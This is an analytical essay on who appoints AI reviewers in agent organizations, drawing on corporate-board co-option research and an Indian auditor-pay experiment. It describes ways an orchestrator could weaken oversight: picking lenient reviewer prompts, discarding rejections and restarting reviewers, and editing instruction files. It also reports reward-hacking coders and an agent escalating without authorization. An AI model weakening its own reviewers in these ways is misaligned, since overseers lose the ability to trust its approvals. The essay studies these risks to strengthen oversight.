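# Appointment lineage and the independence of AI overseers in agent organizations

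## Overseers, appointments and independence in AI agent organizations

An agent organization is a set of AI agents with divided tasks and ranks, in which some agents create or assign work to others. An agent here is a language model run in a software loop, in which it plans a step, acts through tools such as a file editor or web browser, observes the result and repeats. Most agent organizations have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts and creates or directs other agents to do them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent delegates the search for news and company filings to a second agent, the extraction of revenue figures to a third and the trend analysis to a fourth, then writes the summary itself.

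An overseer in an agent organization is an agent, panel or person that reviews other agents' work and can report, block or reverse it. A reviewed agent is one whose work falls within an overseer's remit. Often the orchestrator creates the overseer, writes its instructions and receives its verdict, all in one working session. The question is whether an overseer appointed this way can be independent.

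Examples of connected AI agents are easiest to find in software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few deliberately build such systems. Coding tools were the exception, as they already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

### One software change, from request to approval

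Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges tax twice on refunds. The job is invented, but most of the mechanics come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Italics mark each point where someone gains some control over the checker.

1. The developer types the request. The developer's company has already picked the tool and its settings, and some settings *choose* a checker. An administrator can, for example, make Claude Code route the agent's actions through an automated check, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes.
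2. The orchestrator splits the job. One sub-agent will find the fault, another will write the fix and another will write tests. Nobody reviews the split.
3. The developer wants a reviewer too, and asks the orchestrator to make one. In Anthropic's walkthrough for creating a first sub-agent, which happens to be a code reviewer, Claude writes a file with the reviewer's name, description, tools, model and standing instructions. In that one file it *chooses*, *briefs* and *equips* the checker. The user then opens the file and confirms that it matches the request.
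4. The orchestrator calls the reviewer, or doesn't. Claude delegates when a task matches a sub-agent's description, according to Anthropic, so a description that is too narrow can mean no review at all. This is part of the *brief*.
5. The reviewer receives its materials and permissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has users pass a reviewer only the draft and its sources, and confirm that it knows nothing of the conversation that produced the draft. Users must also check the parent session, because some of its modes override the reviewer's own permission setting. The parent session thus *equips* the checker a second time, whatever the file laid down.
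6. The verdict goes back to the orchestrator. It can order a rework. Unless something prevents it, it can also ignore the verdict and *replace* the reviewer with another under a gentler brief.
7. Automated tests run and a person signs off. That person could still *replace* any checker, but has to notice a reason to. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, point out that a clean run shows that the existing tests pass, and leaves open whether they were the right tests. In this job a sub-agent of the same orchestrator wrote some of them.

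People act at the start and end of this process, and the orchestrator handles the steps in between. It appoints the reviewer to check the sub-agent that wrote the fix, but the reviewer judges the fix against the orchestrator's own plan. The orchestrator may therefore have a conflict of interest. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, executor and critic working in sequence, in which a flawed first plan was the largest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If that holds more widely, the orchestrator, which appoints the reviewer, is the agent most in need of review.

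### Appointment lineage

An overseer's appointment lineage is the chain of decisions that put it in place, traced back to the person or body where the chain starts, called the root of authority. The lineage has three strands: membership (who chose the overseer), mandate (who wrote its brief, which sets what it must examine, by what standard and with what powers), and authority (who grants those powers and can withdraw them).

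For the refund reviewer, all three strands run from the developer through the orchestrator, but other systems route them differently. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the surrounding software creates a dedicated reviewer for each question, so the reviewer's membership strand leads to whoever wrote the software. The orchestrator gives this reviewer no research task, so it starts without a preferred answer. The same system also draws reviewers from agents that have just finished research tasks for the orchestrator, and these already have their own searches and candidate answers. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further and fixes seven roles in advance, including a checker with its own access to the evidence and no stake in the draft.

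Different parties can hold the powers to appoint an overseer, dismiss it and set its mandate. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a hypothetical company of agents with a CEO agent, executive agents and employee agents, where the audit function reports to the CEO agent and, where required, to humans. This works well enough for auditing the employee agents, but badly for auditing the CEO agent if it can also dismiss the auditors. Deciding when review happens is another form of control. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer from a different AI provider examines a coding agent's delivered answers, while a separate gate is meant to select which answers get reviewed. Whoever sets that gate controls part of the reviewer's mandate, even if someone else picked the reviewer.

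Each of these chains eventually leads to a person or a company, so finding a human at the root is weak evidence that an overseer is independent. Reid and colleagues define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the party it works for. The refund reviewer clearly has such a mandate, but its independence depends more on whether the chain above it runs through the agent it reviews.

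Sometimes nobody can trace the chain of appointments. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) warns against documenting human approvals rigorously while leaving agent configuration to vendor defaults and individual engineers, and recommends independent audit of whoever holds authority over agent design. A chain can also be broken at the top. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after someone has terminated the supervisor that launched them. They propose that shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down its sub-agents. This is sensible for workers, but a reviewer launched by the agent it oversees would then stop whenever that agent stops.

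### Lineage is not model ancestry

Model ancestry means the base model and training data behind an AI system. It is easy to confuse with appointment lineage, because people use "independent reviewer" for both a reviewer that someone else appointed and one that runs on a different model.

Suppose the shop's internal audit team runs its own copy of the model that wrote the refund fix. The team writes the brief, gives the reviewer direct access to the code and takes the report to the finance director. This reviewer may well share the author's blind spots, but it is independent of the orchestrator. Suppose instead that the orchestrator picks a model from a rival company, tells it to check only code style and shows it a summary of the change. This reviewer comes from a different model lineage than the author, but it will probably never see the tax error.

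Shared ancestry between an overseer and the agents it oversees is a problem in its own right. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four AI judges favoured their own model family most. But using a different model as the overseer does not change who appoints the overseer.

Deployed systems tend to mix the two kinds of separation. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent running on Google's Gemini escalated without authorization and an overseer running on Claude contributed to detecting it. Besides using a different base model, the overseer had its own context and read the raw data rather than the first agent's summaries. A human who could see all messages between the agents intervened after 12 minutes. Because all these factors were present at once, it is impossible to tell from the incident which of them contributed to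 the detection.

### Formal independence and independence in conduct

An overseer has formal independence when no listed tie connects it to the party it reviews. The list might cover appointment, pay, shared membership or shared infrastructure, but an overseer can be formally independent and still have a tie that the list omits. Independence in conduct is the willingness and ability to report against the reviewed party. For an AI overseer, willingness can be defined as how often it flags faults it had the means to find, without assuming any inner motive.

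An overseer can be formally independent without acting independently. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an auditing agent whose controller is independent of the audited company, but which runs on that company's infrastructure, holds its credentials or can be steered through the outputs of its tools. The paper also criticises a 2026 UK toolkit for public-sector AI, which calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but does not specify how independent they must be.

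*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested about the least independent reviewer possible, a coding agent that checks its own submission for cheating. Self-review helped with every coder tested, though most still produced confirmed cheats. Separate verifiers did better and blocked most cheating. But when the experimenters showed them that the standard evaluator had passed the submission, most verifiers let more cheats through, even though their formal ties had not changed.

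An overseer can be independent of the agents and still be unable to oversee them. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the available time what a change does and how it could go wrong. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody has both. A human approver with no ties to the agents can have authority without capacity because there are too many changes to review.

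### Why people hand review to AI

Romanchuk and Bondar describe the problem with two rates. Let *G* be the number of decisions per day that need approval, and *H* the number that a person can meaningfully verify. While *G* ≤ *H*, the approver can read each change. Agents working in parallel can raise *G* almost without limit, but *H* grows at best in line with the number of staff. Once *G* passes some multiple of *H*, approvers have too little time to understand each decision and rely on proxies such as a passing test result. On this account, adding automated tests then makes the problem worse, because approvers read the results instead of the code.

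The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured the multiple. The sharp threshold is its weakest part, since a steady decline would cause the same trouble, and Anthropic's figures look more like a steady decline. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most prompts are harmless. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

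The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic sells the product that the result favours. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large gap to these factors alone. People do pay attention when the question seems worth it. For example, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in human review of agent-written code. Among reviewers who had handled work from at least two coding agents, approval rates rose by roughly nine or ten percentage points whichever agent wrote the code. This suggests the reviewers changed more than the code did, though the study calls the comparison underpowered.

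People have good reasons to give the checking to AI, but those reasons do not determine who appoints the checker. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic builds the check, and administrators can make it the default or turn it off. The working agent does not choose it. A reviewer that the orchestrator writes for itself also relieves people of the checking, but its appointment traces back to the orchestrator.

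### What the guidance covers

The fullest official advice on agents that create other agents is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn that agents may spawn sub-agents or extend chains of delegation in ways that operators cannot always see. They would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and would allow delegation without approval only if it has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval, so that the agent under review does not set that part of its overseer's mandate.

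The agencies also recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy, and redundant agents that check each other's outputs. They do not specify who should appoint these agents, so an orchestrator that spawned its own policy checker could still be following the advice.

Reid and colleagues describe several controls that deploying organizations can choose from. Organizations can narrow permissions at each step of delegation and check authorization again before every privileged action. They can also limit each human reviewer's workload and plant known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, which tests conduct directly. Reid and colleagues also adopt separation of duties from human organizations, the rule that no single actor may both initiate and approve a consequential action. This rule is harder to apply to agents because it is less clear what counts as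 a single actor. If an orchestrator creates both the coder and the reviewer, a lenient reading would treat them as two actors and conclude that the orchestrator complies.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that its oversight provisions are poorly suited to systems meant to run with little human involvement.

### Direct and indirect evidence

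No known experiment varies who appoints an AI overseer while holding the model fixed, so any claim about how appointment affects an AI reviewer's conduct rests on indirect evidence. Experiments with AI reviewers vary related factors, such as what the reviewer sees, which model it runs on and whether it is separate from the author. Individual cases, such as the evaluation nonprofit METR's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's agents, each show a single real appointment lineage.

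Other research covers people, such as company directors and auditors, but applying it to AI is an inference, and the mechanism may not carry over. Directors and auditors can lose fees, reputation or friends. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, so if fear of dismissal makes human overseers less independent, an AI reviewer may lack that weakness, though it may have others. Reid and colleagues also describe language models that defer to an apparent consensus because their training rewards agreeableness, and agents that treat any request from upstream as sanctioned. A reviewer might treat its orchestrator's brief this way, since the brief comes from upstream.

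## Choosing the members of an oversight body

Company boards offer detailed evidence on what happens when the party under review helps choose its reviewers. A board of directors advises the chief executive, sets their pay and decides whether to dismiss them. Researchers usually count directors as independent if they neither work for the company nor have other significant ties to it. Shareholders elect the board, but they rarely choose between rival candidates. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) points out that chief executives at the very least approve the list of nominees, and that shareholders almost always elect those nominees.

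Nomination capture occurs when the party under review controls who is considered for an oversight post, even if someone else confirms the choice. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) describes how investors criticised Hewlett-Packard's board in 2011 for letting the new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, sit on the committee that looked for new directors. The committee selected four candidates, all with professional ties to Apotheker, although choosing directors was still formally the board's job.

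### How selection weakens oversight

A chief executive with influence over nominations can weaken oversight without giving orders or paying bribes. The simplest way is screening, or favouring candidates who already tend to agree with management. A director chosen this way can be entirely honest and would have voted the same way whoever had appointed them, but screening kept a more sceptical candidate off the board.

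A director who owes a well-paid and prestigious post to the chief executive may, out of gratitude, find it harder to ask awkward questions. Directors also have a reason to stay quiet when they come up for re-election, because the chief executive may influence the next list of candidates. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe a model in which a director who reports a bad sign about the chief executive risks losing the seat if most colleagues disagree. In that model, directors can privately have the same doubt without any of them raising it.

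Screening changes who sits on the board, while gratitude and hopes of reappointment change how a given person behaves there. If screening is the cause, a lenient director should be about as lenient on other boards. If gratitude is the cause, the leniency should appear mainly on the board where the director owes someone the seat. (Friendships and mutual board seats can also create loyalty, but they can do so whoever made the appointment.)

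### Why a board would agree to weaker oversight

It is not obvious why directors would let the person they oversee choose their colleagues. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach proposed an answer in 1998, with a model in which the board and the chief executive bargain. Adams and colleagues set out its steps:

1. The company operates for one period under its current chief executive. The directors use the results to revise their estimate of the executive's ability.
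2. They either hire a replacement or keep the executive. If they keep the executive, the two sides bargain over salary and over who sits on the board.
3. The board that emerges decides whether to pay for a further signal of the executive's ability. A more independent board is more inclined to do so.
4. If the board buys the signal and it is bad enough, the board dismisses the executive. The second period's profits then depend on the ability of whoever is in charge.

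The chief executive values the job beyond its salary, and a further signal can only raise the risk of losing it, so the executive prefers directors who are less inclined to seek one. An executive with poor results cannot insist on such directors, but one with excellent results is hard to replace and can bargain for them.

The directors could offer more money instead. In the model, they give up some independence because they regard their current level as the best one when bargaining starts, and a small move away from an optimum causes very little loss. Suppose that moving a distance *d* from the preferred level causes the board a loss of *c* × *d*², where *c* is a constant. Halving the concession then cuts the loss to a quarter. Salary is different because each extra dollar costs a dollar. The board therefore concedes more on independence than on pay.

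*CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017) explains that, in this model, talented chief executives may end up with less independent boards, and a board's independence may fall over an executive's tenure, even though nobody is corrupt or confused. This makes it harder to show that weak boards cause bad management, because the model predicts weak boards where management has been good.

Early tests mostly supported the model. Adams and colleagues cite one study in which boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares. Another found that boards were more independent under longer-serving chief executives, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Later work is less favourable. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, found that tenure had a small effect on board independence, much smaller than the tendency of boards to stay as they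 were. They also found that share prices rose when powerful chief executives died in office. Prices would be expected to fall if those executives had earned their power through rare ability, so the rise suggests that some of them had stayed on after they stopped being useful and that their boards had not acted.

### When the chief executive helps to pick directors

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, examined board appointments made before American stock exchanges restricted chief executives' role in nominations. They counted the chief executive as involved if the executive sat on the board's nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. The second criterion rests on the assumption that the executive plays a larger role in the choice when there is no committee.

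When the chief executive was involved in choosing directors, companies appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, who have conflicts of interest such as business ties to the company. This is roughly what we would expect if chief executives screened candidates. Investors can also see this, because they can look up a director's business ties.

Shivdasani and Yermack found that when a company announced a new independent director, its share price reacted significantly less favourably if the chief executive had been involved in the selection. All the directors in this comparison met the formal test of independence, but investors apparently valued them less when the chief executive had helped choose them. In the 1998 working-paper version, Shivdasani and Yermack also reported that independent appointees were more likely to sit on many other boards when the chief executive was involved.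 Directors with many seats have less time for each, so a chief executive could get lighter oversight by choosing busy directors, even if they had no particular loyalty to the executive.

A price reaction is an indirect measure. Investors may have been judging the company, since an executive who sits on the nominating committee probably has a weak board already. The measure of involvement is also no longer useful. Coles and colleagues calculated that about 54% of companies had an involved chief executive by this definition in 1998, but only 1.9% did by 2010, after the stock exchanges changed their rules. Chief executives had left the committees, but they may have kept their influence.

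### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues therefore used a measure that needs no committee records: co-option, the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. Their data cover about 18,000 company-years from 1996 to 2010, for large, medium and small American companies in the S&P 1500 index. Average co-option was 0.47, so nearly half of a typical board had joined under the executive it was overseeing. On average, 69% of directors counted as independent, and a board's share of independent directors was almost unrelated to its co-option.

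The main test asks whether boards with more co-option are slower to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. In simplified form, the regression is:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b*(*C* × *R*) + *dR* + *eC* + controls

Here *P* is the probability that the executive is forced out in a given year, *C* is co-option and *R* is the company's stock return over the past year, minus the market's. Poor returns normally raise the risk of dismissal, so *d* is negative. A positive *b* means that co-option weakens this link. Coles and colleagues estimated *b* at 2.0, with a small enough standard error that chance is an unlikely explanation. The link between returns and dismissal weakened by almost two thirds when co-option rose by one standard deviation (0.32) from its average, and it nearly disappeared on a fully co-opted board.

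An increase of one standard deviation in co-option also went with about 7% more pay for executives, or roughly $345,000 a year. Their pay was no more closely tied to the share price, so the increase does not seem to be compensation for taking on more risk. Capital investment also rose, by about 3% of its average. Executives may have invested more because they like to run larger companies, or because they had good projects. The investment result disappeared in comparisons within industries instead of within companies.

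Coles and colleagues found that chief executives' departures tracked poor returns less closely at companies with co-opted boards, but this does not establish that these boards dismissed fewer people. Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, even when the executive left for a better job. In the same regression, more co-option went with more early departures overall. This may be partly mechanical, because co-option tends to climb until an executive leaves and the regression includes only companies with at least one early departure.

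Splitting the independent directors by whether they joined before or after the chief executive, about half in each group, gives the most useful result for thinking about formal independence. A larger share of independent directors who joined after the executive was associated with a weaker link between returns and dismissal, higher pay, pay less tied to the share price, and more investment. A larger share who joined before the executive was associated with the opposite on all four measures. The overall share of independent directors had no clear effect on the link between returns and dismissal, presumably because it combines two groups with opposite associations.

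The usual statistics do not show this change. Over the first decade of a chief executive's tenure, the share of independent directors stayed at around 69%, but independent directors who had joined under the executive steadily replaced those who had joined earlier.

### Whether co-option causes weak monitoring

A strong chief executive could cause both co-option and light monitoring, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts. Co-opted boards also have an innocent reason to react less to a bad year. Directors who have watched an executive succeed for a decade can reasonably attribute one bad year to bad luck. Dismissals would then follow returns less closely even if every director judged the evidence honestly.

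Nobody has randomly assigned directors to companies, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did with auditors, so researchers have to rule out alternative explanations in other ways. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between companies. They controlled for the executive's tenure, and in other tests removed the part of co-option that tenure predicts. They also checked whether co-opted directors were simply inexperienced. The findings mostly held, but none of these checks deals well with an executive whose standing rises for reasons that tenure and recent performance do not capture.

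Coles and colleagues' best attempt to separate the effects of co-option from those of a chief executive's talent uses stock-exchange rules introduced in 2002, which required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors under a sitting chief executive, so co-option rose for a reason unrelated to that executive's talent. Many other reforms were introduced in the same period, so Coles and colleagues used the companies that already complied to estimate the effect of those reforms and subtract it.

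The estimated effect on pay grew from 0.23 to 0.84 and remained statistically strong. The estimate for dismissal grew from 2.0 to 8.9, but it was so imprecise that it only just passed a lenient test of significance. The effect on investment was no longer distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore fairly good for pay, suggestive for dismissal and weak for investment. The estimates for pay and dismissal roughly quadrupled under the new method, which is a reason for caution because they may be picking up something else.

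Guo and Masulis (2019) studied the same wave of exchange rules and found that companies tied dismissals more closely to performance after they had to raise board independence or adopt a fully independent nominating committee. This at first seems to conflict with the previous finding, because the new directors had joined under a sitting chief executive and therefore counted as co-opted. Both findings could be true if these directors monitored better than a board full of insiders but worse than independent directors who predated the executive. It is also possible that joining after the chief executive matters less when the executive did not choose the director, since co-option measures when a director arrived and is only a rough proxy for who wanted them there.

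Ferri and colleagues studied who recommended new independent directors to company boards. A US rule has required companies to disclose this since 2003, but most don't comply, and the source could be identified for only 5,590 of the 20,746 independent directors appointed from 2010 to 2019. They then measured how often at least 20% of shareholders voted against a director at a later re-election, a common sign that investors think the director sides with management.

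| Who recommended the director | Share of directors | Direct tie to the chief executive, among directors with a direct tie to the board | Drew over 20% dissent at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search firm | 42% | 70% | 8% |
| Independent director | 29% | 49% | 14% |
| Chief executive or other executive | 20% | 84% | 20% |

Directors recommended by executives drew the most dissent. These recommendations were more common where the chief executive also chaired the board, a sign of the chief executive's power. The true share of directors recommended by executives is probably above 20%, because companies seem less willing to disclose these recommendations.

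Ferri and colleagues then checked how shareholders had voted on the same people at boards they had joined earlier. If executives were screening for people who generally side with management, their picks should have drawn more dissent there too, but they drew virtually the same amount as other directors. Ferri and colleagues conclude that the recommendation itself seems to affect how directors behave, whether or not they are aware of it.

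This is the most direct evidence on whether the cause is screening or gratitude, and it favours gratitude or something like it. But the check leaves out first-time directors, who have no earlier record. It would also miss an executive who screens for personal loyalty, since a director could be devoted to one chief executive and tough on all others. Shareholders who have read that the chief executive recommended a director may vote against that director for that reason alone. After controlling for the type of company, Ferri and colleagues emphasize that search-firm picks draw less dissent than both other groups, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

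Search firms also deserve some suspicion as an outside safeguard, because the company pays them and they want its business again. About a quarter of their picks had a direct tie to the board, and in 70% of those cases the tie was to the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues think that in some of these cases the firm was mainly certifying a candidate from the chief executive's circle, but they found that this was the exception and that search firms generally widened the field.

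Co-option may also weaken outside checks on a chief executive. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) links co-opted boards to rules that make a company harder to buy. A takeover is one way to remove a poor chief executive when the board will not. If the link is causal, a co-opted board can both fail to remove a poor chief executive and make it harder for a buyer to do so.

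### The case for a friendly board

Adams and Ferreira (2005) argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that a board can be too independent. Boards both advise and monitor the chief executive. An executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also gives it information it can use to judge the executive and intervene. The tougher the board, the more the executive risks by being candid, so a very independent board may hear less. A friendlier board could be better informed and give better advice, which might leave shareholders better off.

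The argument for friendly boards is serious, but it concerns the value of the whole board. A friendly board that knows more may still do less with what it knows when the chief executive is the problem. The argument also depends on the executive controlling the flow of information. If directors can get the facts elsewhere, they gain less by being friendly.

In a related argument about effort, Adams and colleagues describe models in which an executive works hard for a reward that comes only later. A board that can dismiss the executive at any time can use that threat to claw back the reward, so the executive has less reason to do the work. A weaker board cannot make this threat as easily.

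Some evidence fits this more favourable view. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* associates co-opted boards with more corporate innovation, mainly through co-opted *independent* directors. It also finds that pay and dismissals respond less to performance at these companies, and interprets this as helpful protection for executives who take long-term risks. Coles and colleagues treated much the same pattern as a failure of monitoring, though they also mention preliminary results in which company value rises with co-option at firms that depend heavily on specialised human skills. Both interpretations can be right, for different companies. Under either one, co-opted boards are less likely to act on bad results, which is the point that matters most for oversight.

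### What carries over to AI reviewers

Applying these findings to AI reviewers is an inference. Unlike a director, who remembers who appointed them, a newly started language model has no memory of who chose it. Its verdict depends on the model itself, the text and tools it receives, and some randomness in how it generates text. If an orchestrator and an outside auditor choose the same model and give it identical input, the probability of each verdict will be the same in both cases.

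Who appoints an AI reviewer can still matter a great deal, because different appointers will make different choices. Screening should therefore carry over to AI reviewers. An orchestrator can pick a model, a prompt or a running copy that it knows to be lenient. Suppose it drafts five reviewer prompts, and each prompt's chance of catching a certain kind of bug is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 90%. A prompt picked at random would catch the bug 65% of the time on average. The most lenient of the five would catch it only about 48% of the time, even though no reviewer was told to go easy on anyone.

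The orchestrator may not need a second prompt. Suppose the reviewer of the refund fix rejects a faulty fix 80% of the time. If the orchestrator can discard a rejection and start a fresh copy, the chance that at least one of five copies approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This assumes that the copies err independently. Copies of one model will often agree, so the real figure would probably be lower. But a person who sees only the final approval would not know about any earlier rejections.

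Screening could be a bigger problem with AI reviewers than with boards. A chief executive has to guess from reputation how a board candidate will behave, but an orchestrator can test a reviewer on the very work it wants approved, in minutes and with little effort. The orchestrator doesn't have to be trying to escape oversight. If it aims to finish its task and keeps whichever reviewer lets it finish, it will select for leniency anyway, as will a developer who deletes an irritating reviewer.

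Directors remember who got them the job and may feel grateful, but an AI overseer need not, since a fresh copy of a model has no past favour to repay. An agreeable model might still defer to an orchestrator named in its prompt. This could look like loyalty from outside, but it would be much easier to fix than a director's loyalty, because someone can delete the orchestrator's name from the prompt.

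AI reviewers may lack career concerns, but these could arise if a reviewer keeps memories between jobs or reads in its prompt that its continued use depends on satisfying the orchestrator. Selection could have a similar effect even if reviewers have no expectations about future work. If an orchestrator saves and reuses the reviewer prompts that cause the least trouble, lenient reviewers will accumulate. Model vendors, like search firms, may also want repeat business, and customers may stop using a model that rejects too much.

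Hermalin and Weisbach's model also has a plausible counterpart, though the bargaining would take place among people. Users may offer weaker oversight to an orchestrator with a good record, even though the orchestrator does not demand it. They might first let it choose when to call a reviewer, then let it write the reviewer's prompt, then let it replace reviewers that seem slow. Each step would seem almost harmless, as small concessions do in the model. But the orchestrator earned its record under the old reviewers, so that record is weaker evidence of how it will perform under reviewers it chooses itself.

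Adams and Ferreira's argument for friendly boards seems weaker for AI. An orchestrator might well give a strict reviewer a less detailed summary, much as a chief executive might tell a tough board less. But the surrounding software can often give the reviewer the code and logs directly, so a strict reviewer can still get the information it needs.

Co-option does not work well as a measure in agent organizations. Nearly every reviewer starts running after its orchestrator, even if outside software created it, so co-option would be close to 100% almost everywhere. It is more informative to ask who drew up the list of possible reviewers and who could discard a reviewer after seeing its verdict.

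The sizes of the effects found on boards are also a poor guide to AI overseers. Ferri and colleagues' comparison suggests that much of the human effect comes from directors deferring to whoever gave them their seat, which is the part least likely to apply to AI. Screening, which does apply, could be far stronger. An experiment could measure the two separately. To test for deference, researchers would keep the model and the work fixed and change only the appointer's name in the prompt. To test for screening, they would let an orchestrator choose a reviewer from a pool, then compare the faults that reviewer catches with those caught by one drawn at random from the same pool.

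## Setting the overseer's mandate, pay and information

Suppose an administrator at the online shop, rather than the orchestrator, picks the reviewer model, and the orchestrator cannot replace it. The orchestrator might still write the reviewer's instructions, limit how much work the reviewer can do and select what it reads. Any one of these powers could let a faulty refund fix pass review, even though nobody chose the reviewer for its leniency.

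*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI systems, cites audits of companies' environmental and social conduct as a warning. Companies can compromise these auditors by selecting or paying them, the auditors struggle to get access, and the standards are so vague that a certificate may mean very little.

### The brief and the pass criteria

An AI overseer's mandate is mostly the text of its prompt. Suppose the refund fix works for full refunds but not for partial ones, and the refund tests cover only full refunds. If the orchestrator tells the reviewer to approve any fix that passes those tests, the reviewer can follow its instructions exactly and still approve the faulty fix.

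A brief also sets how sure the reviewer must be before it reports something. PhotoStructure, which makes photo-management software, publishes a review prompt that limits Claude to reporting verified bugs. The prompt excludes "speculative future risks" and anything without evidence from the codebase. The company reasonably wants to stop Claude from padding its reviews with suggestions that waste the developer's time. But an orchestrator could use the same wording to keep a reviewer from raising problems. A reviewer that suspected the partial-refund fault but had no permission to run the code could not verify it, so it would have to leave the fault out of its report.

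Some of the brief may sit in files that the reviewed agents can edit. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, automated reviews that enforce a team's written policies need an up-to-date CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, from the build stage. Coding agents with permission to edit that file can change the standard in the same batch of work it is supposed to govern. They may do so without intending to weaken the review, as when an agent adds "partial refunds are out of scope for now" only to record its plan.

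The mandate also sets when reviews happen, which can leave gaps. Anthropic's *Code Review* lets a team run the reviewer once when someone proposes a change, again after every update to it, or only on request. Under the first setting, an agent can pass review and then update the change without triggering another review. Reviewing every update closes this gap but costs the most. Outside investigators face similar limits, as METR did in its inquiry into OpenAI's agents.

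A model reviewing work draws its standards from its training as well as its brief. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, gave nine current models an audit file in which a company's management explained a gap in its accounts with two items. Documents supported only one. Auditing standards do not treat management's word alone as sufficient evidence, but neither the prompt nor the file mentioned this. The models still accepted only the documented item in 371 of 432 trials. So a reviewer may apply a standard even when the orchestrator leaves it out of the brief. But auditing has detailed written standards, and there is probably nothing comparable for judging, say, whether an orchestrator split a job sensibly.

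### Paying auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Under the system a court set up in 1996, the plant chose and paid the firm. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

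Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and the experiment covered 2009 and 2010. A randomly chosen half of the plants came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
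2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

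The other plants stayed under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollutant at the same plant, one from the auditor and one from a college with no stake in the result.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a pollutant as within the legal limit in about 29% of readings. For suspended particles, such as soot, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. The auditors' figures also bunched just under the limit, presumably because a plant that barely complies attracts less attention than a suspiciously clean one. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

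The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also raise the estimated average reduction, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

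Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly. Because the same firms reported differently under different terms, the result cannot be due entirely to better firms joining the new scheme. In the smaller set of readings that the colleges repeated, however, chance could still account for the same-firm difference. Studies of company boards lack equally clear evidence on whether oversight weakens because of who the overseers are or because of the terms they work under.

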